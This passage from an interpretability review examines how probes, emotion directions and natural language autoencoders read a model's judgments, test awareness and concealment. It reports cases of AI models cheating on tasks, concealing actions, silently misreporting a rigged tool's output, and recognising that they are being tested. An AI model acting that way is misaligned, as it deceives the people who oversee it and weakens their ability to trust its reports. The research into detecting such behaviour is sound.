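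These results can be reconciled with the other study, in which probes reversed under a character's prompt. Here the researchers placed the statements in the user's message, where a statement neither obeys nor disobeys the model's instructions, so a probe that tracks compliance would have had much less to respond to.

The truth scores may also partly reflect plausibility. After light training, the old falsehoods scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before, so they started at about 0.38. That is more than a third of the way from false to true, without any role-play. A claim about the aether sounds scientific, and the researchers accept that their probe may track likelihood or coherence. The scores did have some connection to behaviour, although the correlation was only 0.21. Models defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average and 7% of those that scored one standard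 deviation below.

### The layout of the prompt

We have seen that probes for whether a model represents that it is taking a test depend heavily on the prompts used to fit them, partly because of layout. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real user requests, and the benchmark questions often have a fixed form, such as four lettered options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the effect of layout from that of being a test by rewriting user requests as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests.

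| Prompts | Intended class | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0% | 100% |
| User requests as written | Real use | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had clearly learned the layout. Length can't explain the result, because Devbunova had matched the benchmark questions and the original user requests for length. Before matching, the questions had a median of 248 characters and the requests 113, so a probe could have done well just by detecting length. Formality doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the requests as tests when Devbunova rewrote them in an academic tone without changing their layout.

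Training on all four groups reduced the error from 94.5% to 7.2%, but this probe may have learned another proxy. All the prompts for real use came from one collection of user conversations, and all the test prompts came from benchmarks, so the label still matches the source of the text perfectly. It is particularly suspicious that the probe classified all the opening lines of the dialogues as tests, because a single line of everyday conversation contains little to suggest a test. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts. A stricter experiment would leave an entire source out of training and test the probe on it.

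We can run the same kind of check on a probe for the model's judgment. If all the true statements come from an encyclopedia and all the false ones from a language model, we should rewrite both in the same layout and style, match their lengths, and test the probe on statements from a new source.

### What a person would believe

Some proxies are hard to separate from the judgment because they come from the people who supply the labels. Suppose accountants label payments as genuine or fraudulent, and a model is given the same invoices. The accountants' beliefs, the facts and the model's judgments agree on most payments. But if the model detects a forged invoice that the accountants miss, they label the payment genuine while the model judges it fraudulent. A readout trained on their labels could predict what an accountant would believe instead of what the model judges.

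Researchers call the problem of extracting what the model knows in such cases "eliciting latent knowledge". More labels from the same accountants wouldn't solve it, and neither would requiring the readout to be consistent. A consistency requirement can't rule out an accountant's beliefs, just as it couldn't rule out those of Alice, the character in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

We can test for this proxy by giving the labelers less evidence than the model. An experimenter could forge some invoices, hide the signs of forgery from the accountants, and show the model everything. If the readout classifies these payments as genuine even though the model has detected the forgery, it is tracking the accountants' judgment rather than the model's. But the test only works where the experimenter knows the answer. If a model can answer questions that no person can, nobody can build the test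 for those questions, and we have to hope that a readout that passed on simpler ones still works.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes three kinds of claims: claims about the text a model has read, about what an activation contains, and about the wider process in the model, such as what it plans. We can check the first kind by reading the text. The other two, which include most claims about a model's judgment, raise the problem of latent knowledge.

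### Emotions or situations

Even when steering along a direction works, there can be more than one plausible reading of what it represents. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Anthropic used directions for 171 emotions, which researchers had derived from stories about characters who feel them. On one reading, the model has internal states that work like emotions and cause its behaviour. On the other, the model represents features of its situation, such as having few options left or being under observation, and the emotion directions respond because people describe these situations in emotional language.

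Both readings fit some of the results. The model's desperation score rose while it was failing at a task and dropped once it found a way forward, even if that was cheating. The drop could be relief, or it could reflect that the model now had an option. In another episode, the scores for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris counts this against the emotional reading because the model hadn't achieved anything. That argument is weak, since a person who wrongly believes that a proof works would be satisfied too.

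Steering the model along directions for negative emotions made destructive actions less common, and so did steering it towards a perfectionist personality. Perfectionism is a trait rather than an emotion, so Peiris suggests that all of these directions put the model in a careful, risk-aware context. The directions might instead reduce destructive actions in different ways.

Peiris proposes to settle the matter by applying both kinds of instrument to the same episodes. For the episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, Anthropic reported sparse-autoencoder features and verbal descriptions of activations, but no emotion scores. If the features for concealment are strongly active while the emotion scores stay flat, the emotion directions are missing something important. Desperation could still contribute to cheating in other episodes. For those, Peiris suggests checking whether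 features related to cheating become active before the score for desperation rises.

Peiris also asks for the cosine between each concealment feature and its ten nearest emotion directions. A feature for unsafe code had a cosine of about 0.13 with each of its ten. It would be better to calculate how much of a feature lies in the space that all 171 emotion directions span, because small overlaps can add up. If ten directions at right angles each have a cosine of 0.13 with a feature, together they account for 10 × 0.13², or 17%, of its squared length.

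The value axis in Qwen3-8B has the same ambiguity. Activation along it falls just before the model backtracks, so the axis might represent the model's confidence that its current approach is right, or only whether the model has an approach to pursue.

### Models with a known preference

We can avoid some of this ambiguity by training a preference into a model ourselves. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, invented 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine. Each character has random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the product. The value of an option is

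U = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is the weight for attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value on it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. The model learns only from examples of choices and never sees the weights.

Suppose Samsa's weights are −80 for noise and +100 for price, and the other attributes are equal. A machine halfway up the range for noise and 90% of the way up for price gets −40 + 90 = 50. A quieter and cheaper one, at 10% and 40%, gets −8 + 40 = 32. Samsa therefore prefers the louder, more expensive machine. A readout that tracks what most people want would rank them the other way round, so random weights also help to expose a readout that tracks what a human would believe instead of the model's judgment.

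Atkinson and colleagues estimated the learned weights from the model's choices and, in a separate conversation, asked the model to state them. Early in training, the weights estimated from Qwen3-32B's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but its stated weights correlated at only about 0.25 with the estimated ones. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to describe its preferences.

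The early version of the model is well suited to testing a readout, because its choices differ from the weights it states. A direction for preference should predict the choices, and one that predicts the stated weights better than the choices is probably tracking what the model would say. Atkinson and colleagues didn't fit such a direction, but others could use their method to create models for this test.

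Their experiments also suggest which layers to examine. They added a new character to each version of the model and measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and for describing preferences. In models that described their preferences accurately, layer 38 mattered most for both. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 mattered most for describing, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. A researcher who looked for the preference only at layer 38 of an inaccurate model might find little, or find what the model uses to describe itself.

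These are simple preferences of characters the model is choosing for, so a readout that works on them may not work on the assistant's own preferences. But it would be hard to trust a readout anywhere else if it failed on these.

### Self-reports and shuffled labels

A researcher might also try to validate a readout by asking the model about it. The researcher scores some sentences along a direction, labels each one "high" or "low", shows the model some labeled examples, and asks it to label new ones. If the model succeeds, it may seem to be reporting its own activations, but its answers are graded against the same readout that the test is meant to validate.

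Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this with sentences about right and wrong actions, such as telling a baby that you love or hate her. They fitted a probe to the moral labels, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted the probe's scores well above chance. Then they shuffled the labels and fitted the probe again, which produced an arbitrary direction that still gives every activation a definite score. The model predicted these new scores only slightly better than it would have by always choosing the more common label. So its original success could have come from reading the sentences and judging whether the actions were wrong.

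A model's agreement with a readout is therefore poor evidence for the readout, because the model's answer and the readout may both depend on the same obvious property of the text. Models may still have some access to their activations, just as a person can report being in pain but not an arbitrary combination of nerve signals.

A second control uses only the input. Yalon and colleagues measured the strength of two competing beliefs, such as Paris and Rome as the capital of France, and asked models to predict which of three levels each strength fell into. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the representations of just two names from each case, such as "France" and "Rome", taken before the model's first layer. On Gemma 3 27B, these probes were right 57% and 50% of the time for the two beliefs, compared with 48% and 42% for the model's own predictions. The strengths may therefore partly reflect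 how common the names are. This does not affect Yalon and colleagues' finding that amplifying a belief changes the answer, but the models' reports add little evidence to it.

Singh and colleagues also examined whether models can tell when someone has added a concept to their activations. As a control, they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B still often reported that the concept had been added to their activations. The reports seem to reflect that something is unusual, whatever its source.

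### Agreement with another instrument

A result is more convincing if a second instrument, built in a different way, agrees with it. A second instrument is also useful because training a model against a readout can break the readout's link to the judgment. Options include sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

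‖h − reconstruction(z)‖².

The method doesn't use labels that mark activations as judgments or lies, so flaws in a probe's labels can't affect it. Training the two copies first on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5 keeps the descriptions readable. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, rising to 60% to 80% with further training.

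One example comes close to a judgment that the model doesn't state. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The descriptions also mentioned deception and an incorrect result at the token where it misreported the tool's output. An analysis with sparse-autoencoder features also indicated that the model had calculated 491 in advance and relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

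Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if at least one description mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. The rate was 4% for real coding sessions. The measured rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the tasks to look more realistic.

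The realistic versions often also differ in layout, so format could explain part of that last effect, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried not to count descriptions that only mentioned a task's format. They also warn that the rates aren't calibrated, because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. On a blackmail scenario, the model mentioned the test more often than the descriptions did.

A larger problem is that the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the description included a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training can't prevent such errors, because a description only has to contain enough information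 to identify the activation, and it can do that while being wrong about what the activation represents.

Denamganaï's experiment supports this. The reconstructor compared each activation with the verbalizer's description of it and with descriptions of activations from other conversations. The right description matched better in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one false claim, the right one matched better only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. That test covered only 35 cases and relied on the original descriptions being true, though they often get some details wrong. The false claims were about the conversation itself. Claims about what the model believes are probably harder to assess, since nobody can check them against the text.

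Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the method did bring out information that a model couldn't readily state. Qwen3-8B was better at naming an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. They also reduced false claims by briefly rewarding accurate ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

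Another of their tests resembles the Sydney case. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether its answer changed, which showed whether the mark had misled the model or it would have made a mistake anyway. Another model then had to predict which it was from a description of the activation at the mark. Its accuracy improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor any of the changes to the method improved it much further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the mark. If so, no readout of those activations could reliably show whether a model that answers "Sydney" is deferring to the user or making its own mistake.
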